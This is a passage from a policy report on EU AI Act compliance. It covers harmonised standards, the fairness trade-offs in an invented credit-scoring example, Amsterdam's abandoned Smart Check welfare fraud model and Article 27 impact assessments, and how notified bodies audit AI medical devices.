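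Before citing a standard, the Commission checks, among other things, whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. About a dozen officials tried these checks on all the drafts in February 2025. The main problems they found were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

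In October 2026 the Commission also proposed reforms to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal came too late to help with most of the first drafts of the AI standards.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286:2026, the first standard to complete the process, helps the credit-scoring company with the first of its three verifications. If the company's procedures follow the standard, authorities presume that they meet Article 17. The standard applies to every sector, and CEN-CENELEC describes it as a framework for governance, control over a system's life cycle, and documentation.

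It does not help much with the second verification. Whether a program may refuse 30% of reliable recent arrivals falls under the standards on risk, data and bias.

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 on how an organisation manages its AI. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. The formal reason is that the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission considered whether the standard could serve for Article 17, but found "foundational differences" from the Act in its concept of risk and overall aim. Under the Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm, including harm to an applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses. International management standards define risk more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a manager could treat the same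 refusal mainly as lost business or bad publicity.

Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. In a webinar on the new standard, the certification company BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

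| What Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design control and testing for each AI system | General rules for making products | Requirements for processes, with controls the company can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Nothing | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
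| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing | Nothing |

BSI has a commercial interest in new standards, but the comparison fits the Commission's conclusion. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of the work it has already done to meet Article 17, but it still has to show that it meets the rest of the article.

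The main European draft standards that were unfinished in July 2026 cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, the quality of datasets and conformity assessment, according to a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The risk management draft was completed in December 2025 and went to the Commission before public enquiry, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment only in October 2026, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026).

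The main European draft standard on accuracy in Luxembourg's list covers computer vision, so it is of little use for credit scoring. An international draft, ISO/IEC 4213, is more relevant because it covers how to measure how well AI systems classify cases and predict numbers. Following it would give no presumption of conformity unless the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

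### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The drafting happens largely in private. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the minutes of JTC 21 or the affiliations of its members. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public could not see whose interests its members represented.

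The Commission replied that it had no official figures, but pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a consultant with technology companies as clients might count as independent. The complainant had asked for such clients to be made public. The Commission also said it could not apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge.

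The EU pays organisations for consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses to take part in standard-setting, which gives industry some counterweight. The small-business organisation leads the group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness. But the consumer organisation receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, and this money covers all standards, not only those on AI.

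The Commission's main legal argument was that a draft standard is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so a court ruling that gives the public access to cited standards does not extend to drafts and minutes. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied that the court had not decided that question (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

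Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but asked it to use its means to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. Their practical effect is uncertain because the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow them, and following them would only mean encouraging two private organisations.

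### Can a standard decide what is fair?

Secrecy would matter less if the committee only chose between technical methods. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry, Anjinho wrote that the standards bodies would also face "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and rights. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had made a similar objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights.

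Credit scoring shows why the objection is serious. Suppose a version of the program scores 1,000 long-term residents, of whom 5% would default, and 1,000 recent arrivals, of whom 10% would. Among reliable people, it treats the two groups alike, and it does the same among defaulters.

| | Long-term residents | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants approved | 855 of 950 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
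| Future defaulters approved | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All applicants approved | 87.5% | 85% |
| Defaults among approved loans | 2.3% | 4.7% |

Reliable applicants have the same chance of getting a loan in either group, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But the groups have different approval rates, and approved loans to recent arrivals are twice as likely to fail. The program is therefore unfair under two other definitions, one requiring equal approval rates and the other requiring equal failure rates among approved loans.

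Better engineering can shrink the conflict but rarely removes it. Let *d* be the share of a group that would default, *a* the share of those defaulters whom the program approves, and *g* the share of reliable applicants whom it approves. If *q* is the default rate among approved loans, then

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *d*/(1 − *d*) × *a*/*g*.

When *a* and *g* are the same for both groups but *d* differs, *q* must differ too, unless the program catches every defaulter and *a* is zero. A bank could lower *q* for recent arrivals by giving them a stricter cut-off, but it would then refuse more of the reliable ones, and using different cut-offs for ethnic groups could itself break discrimination law. A committee cannot use technical skill to decide which of these gaps matters most.

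The abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes a draft standard that defines concepts and measures for assessing and treating bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". As far as the abstract shows, the company decides which differences between groups it does not want, and the standard governs how it looks for them and what it does when it finds them.

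This is a fair reply to the charge that engineers would impose their own values on everyone else. But it does little for the rejected applicant, because the company selling the product makes the value choice instead of a committee. Napolitano argues that companies will keep considerable power over what counts as fair. Discrimination law limits that power, but usually only after a system is in use. Napolitano's example is Facebook's system for showing job advertisements, which equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found discriminatory in 2025.

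Even without choosing between definitions of fairness, a standard could require the credit-scoring company to report all four rows of the table above, to say which gap it chose to reduce and why, to test on people whose data it had not used in development, and to include a minimum number from each group. This would make it harder for the company to look at the results first and then choose whichever measure made its program look best. Legislators and courts would still have to decide how large a gap is lawful, and neither has yet set a number for credit scores.

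### Should an outsider check?

The legislators explained the exemption from outside audit in recital 125 of the Act. They argued that professional certifiers have experience in product safety, while the listed systems pose risks of a different kind. They therefore limited outside audits of these systems to biometrics, "at least in an initial phase". A certifier who knows how to test a pressure valve has no obvious advantage in judging whether a bank treats immigrants fairly. An audit by such a certifier might add a certificate and a fee but little knowledge, and the certificate could make the bank less careful.

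Defenders of the exemption also point to cost. The main official estimates date from April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal. The Commission assumed an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 and estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 by 2025. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's value. For deployers, the Commission estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the time staff spend on human oversight.

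These figures are old, rest on a draft that legislators later changed substantially, and leave out a large expense for some firms. A study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated in 2021 that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. That would burden the invented company of 40 people far more than the €7,000. But the company needs the system under internal control too, so the expense is relevant to the Act as a whole and has little bearing on outside audits.

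How expensive the audit alone would be for each customer depends largely on how many share the bill. If it cost €22,500, three times the Commission's highest figure for verification, that would be 13% of the value of a €170,000 system built for a single customer. Split among 20 banks, the same audit would cost each one €1,125.

Limited audit capacity is a stronger argument for self-assessment at the moment. The Commission assumed in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. If every listed system had needed a certificate from the start, the few organisations now seeking designation for biometrics would also have faced a queue of hiring, education, welfare and credit systems. Providers would have had to wait or stay off the market.

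Critics reply that the systems left to self-assessment are the ones where a company's interests and the public's differ most. A bank notices when a credit program approves people who default, because it loses money. It has much less reason to notice when the program refuses people who would have repaid, and those people cannot see the file. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposal's heavy reliance on self-assessment, and civil society groups have called for wider third-party checks.

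The TÜV association has also argued for outside assessment of high-risk AI before sale. Its members sell audits and would gain from the change, which is a reason to discount its claims about how much audits achieve but does not make its argument wrong. The EU's data protection authorities do not sell audits, and their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* recommended making such assessment the general rule for high-risk AI because nobody yet fully understood the risks.

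The defenders' other safeguard is punishment after the fact, which is limited for small companies. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a provider's duties, but for small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two. If the credit-scoring company has a turnover of €6 million, its maximum fine is €180,000. An authority would also have to discover the problem first, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know how the program treats other people has little reason to complain.

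An outside auditor would probably have helped with some of the weaknesses in this example but not others. A competent auditor reading the file would have asked why the company tested its fix on the same people it had used to develop the fix, and what happens at a bank whose loan officers are too busy to review refusals. Asking these questions takes statistical competence and some distance from the product more than experience with fundamental rights, which weakens the argument in recital 125. But the auditor would have had no better basis than the company for deciding that a gap of five percentage points was acceptable.

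The Commission can change this arrangement without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other seven listed areas through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The phrase "or parts thereof" seems to permit less than a full audit, such as an outside review of the technical documentation. Before acting, the Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

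Both conditions favour waiting. Internal control starts only in December 2027, and companies do not have to publish their files, so evidence that it fails will come mainly from complaints and from investigations that authorities open on their own initiative. Certifiers have little reason to hire experts in credit scoring while no law requires anyone to buy their audits.

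## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the deployer's impact assessment

Outsiders can rarely judge how well an organisation has assessed its own AI system, but they can in Amsterdam's case. From 2019 to 2023 the city worked on Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for investigation. In response to a public records request, the city gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports documents, code and several versions of the model. They investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the method and most of the figures.

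The AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply, but they would almost certainly have covered Smart Check because it profiled people applying for welfare benefits. The city built the model for its own use, so it would have been both provider and deployer.

### How Smart Check worked

A caseworker reads each application for benefits in Amsterdam and sends doubtful ones to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Amsterdam wanted the model to do the initial screening so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents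 facing debt collection.

Amsterdam had reason to be careful because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that drew up risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

For Smart Check, its welfare fraud model, Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each input contributed to a score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

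The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam pointed out that if caseworkers had judged one ethnic group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The city admitted that staff had some freedom to decide which cases counted as "investigation-worthy". These cases also made up more than half of the training data, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

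### Which errors should be equal?

Amsterdam had to decide what equal treatment meant before it could test for it. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
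| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

This was a reasonable choice, but it would still have allowed unequal treatment. In these figures, about 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 40% of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the second row to 13.7% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.7/40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The figures also depend on staff judgements about who needed investigating, so part of the difference between the groups may come from bias.

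### The advisers, the clients and the first test

The city consulted its own data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, whose contract cost €35,000. All three approved the project.

In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on welfare. The council called for the project to stop in March 2022. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, it objected that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the data processing disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

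The city removed age and some other inputs and carried on. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved the model because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. But the council had found a real problem with the inputs before the city ran its first full test.

Amsterdam tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-investigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

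The city measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city would have known that the model was biased but not whether the existing procedure was any better.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the association in the training data between the circumstances of non-Western applicants and errors.

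The gap between nationalities nearly disappeared on the city's chosen measure, but the gap between men and women remained. Lighthouse Reports found that two other gaps had grown, one between full-time parents and other applicants, and one between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong. Part of this was unavoidable because definitions of fairness conflict here in the same way they do in credit scoring.

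Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. The city could have tested some of these subgroups, but each one has fewer people to count.

Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, was written for the pilot. It says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics.

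### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, though Openresearch.amsterdam says it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 new applications. An employee checked each application the model flagged before a colleague began a full investigation, and a third person made the final decision on benefits.

Lighthouse Reports found that, compared with the old procedure, the model mostly led to more investigations and barely raised the share that found a problem. The bias had also reversed, so the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The earlier checks had not predicted these results.

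The threshold probably explains much of the rise in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of new applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 would mean odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Among new applications, the odds would be 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or 0.096, which is a chance of about 9%. Investigators would be looking into people who had very likely done nothing wrong. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags.

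The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. If it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, that would be 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of applicants, the same relative gap would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

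The city's account differs from the journalists'. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' figures have limits too. Data protection law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data.

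The disagreement may be partly because the pilot lacked a good comparison. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city would have learned more if caseworkers had independently sorted the same 1,600 applications.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end it, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, not including Deloitte's fee.

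Applications went back to the caseworkers, although the city had measured their bias and not corrected it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept because returning to a biased procedure was also a decision.

### What Article 27 requires

From 2 December 2027, a city will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses a system like Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. Public bodies and private providers of public services will need one for high-risk systems in every listed area except critical infrastructure. Other deployers will need one only for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. Systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product are exempt, so a hospital won't need an assessment for an AI medical device of that kind.

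The current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, lists six elements. The table applies them to Smart Check.

| What the deployer must set out | What it could have caught in Amsterdam |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | That the model would replace the caseworkers' sorting, leaving no comparison during the pilot |
| How long and how often it will use the system | That the city would score every applicant, although about 3% of applications are fraudulent |
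| The people and groups likely to be affected | That parents needed a test of their own, which the city did not run |
| The specific risks of harm to those people | That age could be a discriminatory input, and that a wrongful flag could delay an applicant's money |
| How people will oversee the system | Whether staff would check each flag themselves or simply trust the score |
| What it will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Who could stop the pilot, at what gap between groups, and how an applicant could contest a flag |

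Most entries in the right-hand column hold only if whoever writes the assessment is diligent. A city could list "all applicants" as the affected group and satisfy the wording without considering parents. A written assessment would probably not have revealed the bias against non-Western applicants, because the city found it by running the model on real cases and Article 27 doesn't require a deployer to test anything. As the provider, Amsterdam would have had to test the model under other articles, but a city that buys a finished system can rely on what the seller tells it.

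The surplus flags and the reversed bias appeared only in live use. The city knew that its training data had an unusual mix of cases, so a careful assessment could have listed both as possibilities, but it could not have measured either.

The duty applies to the first use. If the deployer later considers that one of the six elements has changed, it must update its answers. In "similar cases", a term the article does not define, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider made. A second city that bought Smart Check might argue that Amsterdam's assessment was close enough, even though the two cities had different caseworkers and applicants.

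The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results by sending it a completed template. The deployer can be exempt from this step if an authority has allowed the system's urgent use for exceptional reasons. Public bodies also put a summary of the findings in the EU database when they register their use of the system.

The AI Office published the template as a draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft has questions for each of the six elements, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans an online version. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their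 own systems, so it may still change in response to practical problems.

### The overlap with data protection

Amsterdam had already carried out a data protection impact assessment for Smart Check. EU data protection law requires one when a planned use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Such an assessment describes the planned use, the risks to people and the safeguards, so it covers much of what Article 27 requires.

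Under the original AI Act, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection one. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer can refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment, and the template must allow for this. Pandit and Rintamäki (2025), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, had already compared the information the two assessments require, aiming to automate its reuse.

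Reuse saves work, but the assessments have slightly different purposes. A data protection assessment might record that only authorised staff can see an applicant's score. That limit protects the applicant's privacy but does not help someone who is investigated because the score is wrong.

The data protection assessment also covers whether the organisation needs to use the data at all and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Article 27's six elements leave this out, although it was the Participation Council's most basic objection. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined 64-page form, puts necessity and proportionality in its data protection part, along with the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses. A deployer that reads only Article 27 could miss both the necessity and proportionality questions and those opinions.

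Article 4a(2) also lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check for bias, on the same conditions as providers. Amsterdam's tests used nationality, which counts a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents as Dutch, so they could have missed discrimination against many people from migrant families. But the article does not require deployers to run checks using sensitive data.

### Form-filling or local knowledge?

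Amsterdam did far more paperwork than Article 27 will require. Besides the data protection assessment, its entry in the Algorithm Register lists a human rights and algorithms assessment, an AI impact assessment, an information security scan and an ethical guide. The city went ahead with the project anyway, then abandoned it after a few months of real use. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had used every tool of responsible AI and had still continued with "fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had hidden political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as whether the city should profile applicants at all.

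The city last changed the register entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still describes the model as fairer and more effective than caseworkers and does not mention the pilot's results. Under Article 27 too, the deployer decides whether the answers in its impact assessment are out of date.

Another weakness is that Article 27 requires the assessment only before first use, which can be long after a city has signed a contract or paid for development. Amsterdam had worked on Smart Check for years before its council members learned of it, in the month the pilot was due to start. By then a negative assessment would have meant writing off most of the money. A deployer can avoid this by doing the assessment before it buys the system, or by making the purchase conditional on the result, but the Act requires neither.

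Outside review is also limited. Under Article 27, the authority receives a completed form but has no duty to examine it. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Zooming in on AI* that consulting the people affected is only recommended. It adds that the European Parliament's June 2023 version would have required more, including detailed plans for reducing harm and an account of the risks to marginalised groups. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls involving stakeholders essential.

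The main argument for leaving the assessment to the deployer is that nobody else knows the people and the procedure well enough. Amsterdam offers good evidence for this. The city measured its own caseworkers and learned that they wrongly flagged more women than men. It also asked benefit recipients and learned that they would see year of birth as a discriminatory input. An auditor in another country would probably not have known either of these things.

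Consulting benefit recipients early may matter more than promising them a remedy later. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection of it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in the development of such systems. A deployer that only adds a complaints procedure to its form would therefore do little to answer the Participation Council's objections.

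But Amsterdam consulted its clients and tested its caseworkers by choice, and other public bodies have done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A compulsory form might at least make such organisations write down who could be harmed, but it would not make them test their models for bias.

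Evidence on completed assessments is still limited, and none of it concerns Article 27 because that duty has not begun. The best evidence may come from the Netherlands, where Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that de Zwart once led, used public records requests to ask ten municipalities for all impact assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms. The group warns that poor data management can make decisions unlawful. For example, a city's records might still show savings that an applicant has since spent, causing the algorithm to classify the person as ineligible for benefits. An assessment that covers only the model's design could easily miss this problem.

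An outside reviewer could check whether the deployer had used its knowledge, but could not replace that knowledge. In Amsterdam, a reviewer might have asked why the project continued after the clients' council had rejected it, and why the pilot had no independent comparison with caseworkers. The template could cover part of this with little extra work if it included questions about whom deployers consulted and what objections they received. Deployers could still consult nobody, but they would have to tell the authority that they had not.

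## AI medical devices and Europe's existing auditors

Under the AI Act, a city can start using a welfare model, or a bank a credit-scoring program, that no outsider has examined. But when a European hospital buys AI software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, a private auditor has usually already examined the maker's procedures. EU law has required these auditors, called notified bodies, to review riskier medical devices since the 1990s. The current rules, the Medical Device Regulation, have applied since May 2021 and are stricter than those in force at the time of the French breast implant scandal.

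This example also uses an invented company, which has 60 employees and makes software that checks chest CT scans and marks spots that could be lung cancer. A radiologist looks at the scan and the marks, then writes the report.

### The device audit

The Medical Device Regulation (European Union, 2026, consolidated text) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed lung cancer can kill, so an auditor might want the chest tool in class III. The company would probably argue for IIb, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway and the tool only adds marks.

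The class also determines whether the tool is high-risk under the AI Act. A device in class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body, which makes diagnostic AI of this kind high-risk. Most class I software needs no outside assessment, so the high-risk rules for products don't apply to it.

Suppose the auditor accepts class IIb. Its staff visit the company and check the quality management system, including how the company designs software, handles complaints and releases updates. They also read technical files. For class III devices and most class IIb implants, they assess the file for every device. For other class IIb devices, they can assess the file for a representative device from each group of similar ones. If the company sells six similar scan readers, the auditor may read one file before issuing the certificate and sample others in later years. A hospital could therefore buy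 certified software whose file the auditor has not yet read.

The file has to include clinical evidence. For software, the company needs to show that the spots the program looks for are linked to cancer, that the program detects them reliably, and that it works for the patients and clinics it is meant for. The company can use its own study, published research, or data on an equivalent device.

Reviewing such evidence takes more than reading the headline result. Suppose radiologists read scans from 200 patients with lung cancer without the tool and find 160 of the cancers. Some weeks later, they read the same scans with the tool and find 170. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

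| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the tool | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Found with the tool | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Found only with the tool | 14 | 30 |
| Found only without the tool | 4 | 20 |
| Chance of a split this uneven if the tool made no difference | 3% | 20% |

Both studies show the same improvement, but study A is much stronger evidence for it. Study B also points to a danger, since radiologists using the software missed 20 cancers that they had found without it. Perhaps they dismissed doubtful spots because the software had not marked them. An auditor who sees only the totals cannot tell the two studies apart.

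The certificate lasts at most five years. During that time the auditor inspects the company at least once a year, with at least one unannounced visit every five years. The company must collect complaints, report serious incidents and keep its clinical evaluation up to date.

### What the AI Act adds

From 2 August 2028 the chest tool will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43(3), in the final text of the 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), the maker follows the procedure in the device law, and the auditor assesses the AI requirements as part of it. The auditor also checks the maker's quality management system against Article 17 of the AI Act. The maker can build the AI procedures into the system it already runs for devices.

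The article also gives notified bodies several of the powers they have over the stadium company's face recognition system, including access to data, further tests and, as a last resort, access to the model. It does not require a separate application or certificate for the AI system's technical documentation. Team-NB describes the result as a single integrated procedure and says the amendments did not change its format.

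Sampling presumably carries over too, since the device procedure stays in place. If so, the auditor might check the training data for one of the company's six scan readers before certification and the others later. Article 43(3) does not directly address sampling, which matters more for AI than for most devices because two programs with identical procedures can fail in different ways if the company trained them on different scans.

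Some software is high-risk by both routes. For example, a program that decides which emergency patients to treat first can be a medical device and is also listed in Annex III. Under the amended article, it must go through the device procedure, so it gets an outside audit that most other listed systems do not.

Article 43(3) allows self-assessment for some other regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Medical device law doesn't give the maker of the chest tool this option.

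### The dispute over training data

The Commission's proposed amendments would have removed the auditor's right to examine data, because they left the relevant points of Annex VII out of Article 43(3). In a position paper, BSI (2026) warned that notified bodies would "no longer be allowed to review or test datasets" for regulated products, and asked legislators to restore the references. The final text includes all of them. Recital 18, which explains the changes to Article 43(3), doesn't mention the data or give a reason for keeping the right to examine it.

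BSI probably overstated the danger. Auditors who lost their express right to see the data would not have been banned from looking at them, and device law already lets an auditor demand further evidence or tests. BSI also sells these audits, so it gains if they cover more. But a maker could have refused a request for the data more easily if legislators had just deleted the right to see them.

The chest tool shows why the right matters. Suppose most of the training scans with cancer came from one specialist hospital, whose scanner prints a small symbol in the corner of each image, and most of the healthy scans came from elsewhere. The network could learn to rely on the symbol to identify cancer. If the company's test scans came from the same hospitals, the results would look excellent, and so would a written summary of the data. An auditor who opened a few hundred images might notice the symbol,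 hide it, and see whether the accuracy dropped.

Access may be harder to arrange in practice than the article suggests. A company that trained its network on a hospital's own computers may never have had a copy of the scans, and the hospital has its own duties to patients. Annex VII allows remote access, but this helps only if the hospital has kept the same images and agrees to let the auditor see them.

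### Auditing before designation

Notified bodies for medical devices can assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act. Article 43(3) of the Act allows this if the authority that approved them for devices also assessed them against four paragraphs of Article 31, which cover independence, impartiality, integrity and competent staff. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

BSI sees little difficulty with the first three conditions because device law has similar ones. The competence condition is harder because authorities that approved bodies for medical devices checked whether their staff understood medical devices, often before the AI Act existed. Under a strict reading, a body approved in 2020 would need a new check to meet the condition. A generous reading would let it certify the data used to develop a cancer detector based on the earlier check that its staff understood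 scanners.

BSI also complained that the proposal did not specify what device auditors may do during the 18 months before the deadline, or whether an authority could require full designation sooner. The final wording leaves much of this open. Recital 18 also describes the power to assess AI as lasting 18 months from the amendments' entry into force, until January 2028. The AI requirements for devices start only in August 2028, so on this reading the power would expire six months before any maker needed it.

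The article itself sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power, so a body that applies on time could perhaps continue while its authority considers the case. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, which favours the body. Makers will probably want a clearer answer before they pay for an assessment.

The new single application may not help because, as BSI pointed out, the Medical Device Regulation did not provide for one. BSI wants authorities to treat AI as an extension of a body's existing designation and check only the new skills. That would avoid repeating checks on matters such as independence, and it would also make designation easier for BSI. Authorities would then have to be strict about the new skills, because no other part of the procedure tests them.

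### How much capacity there is

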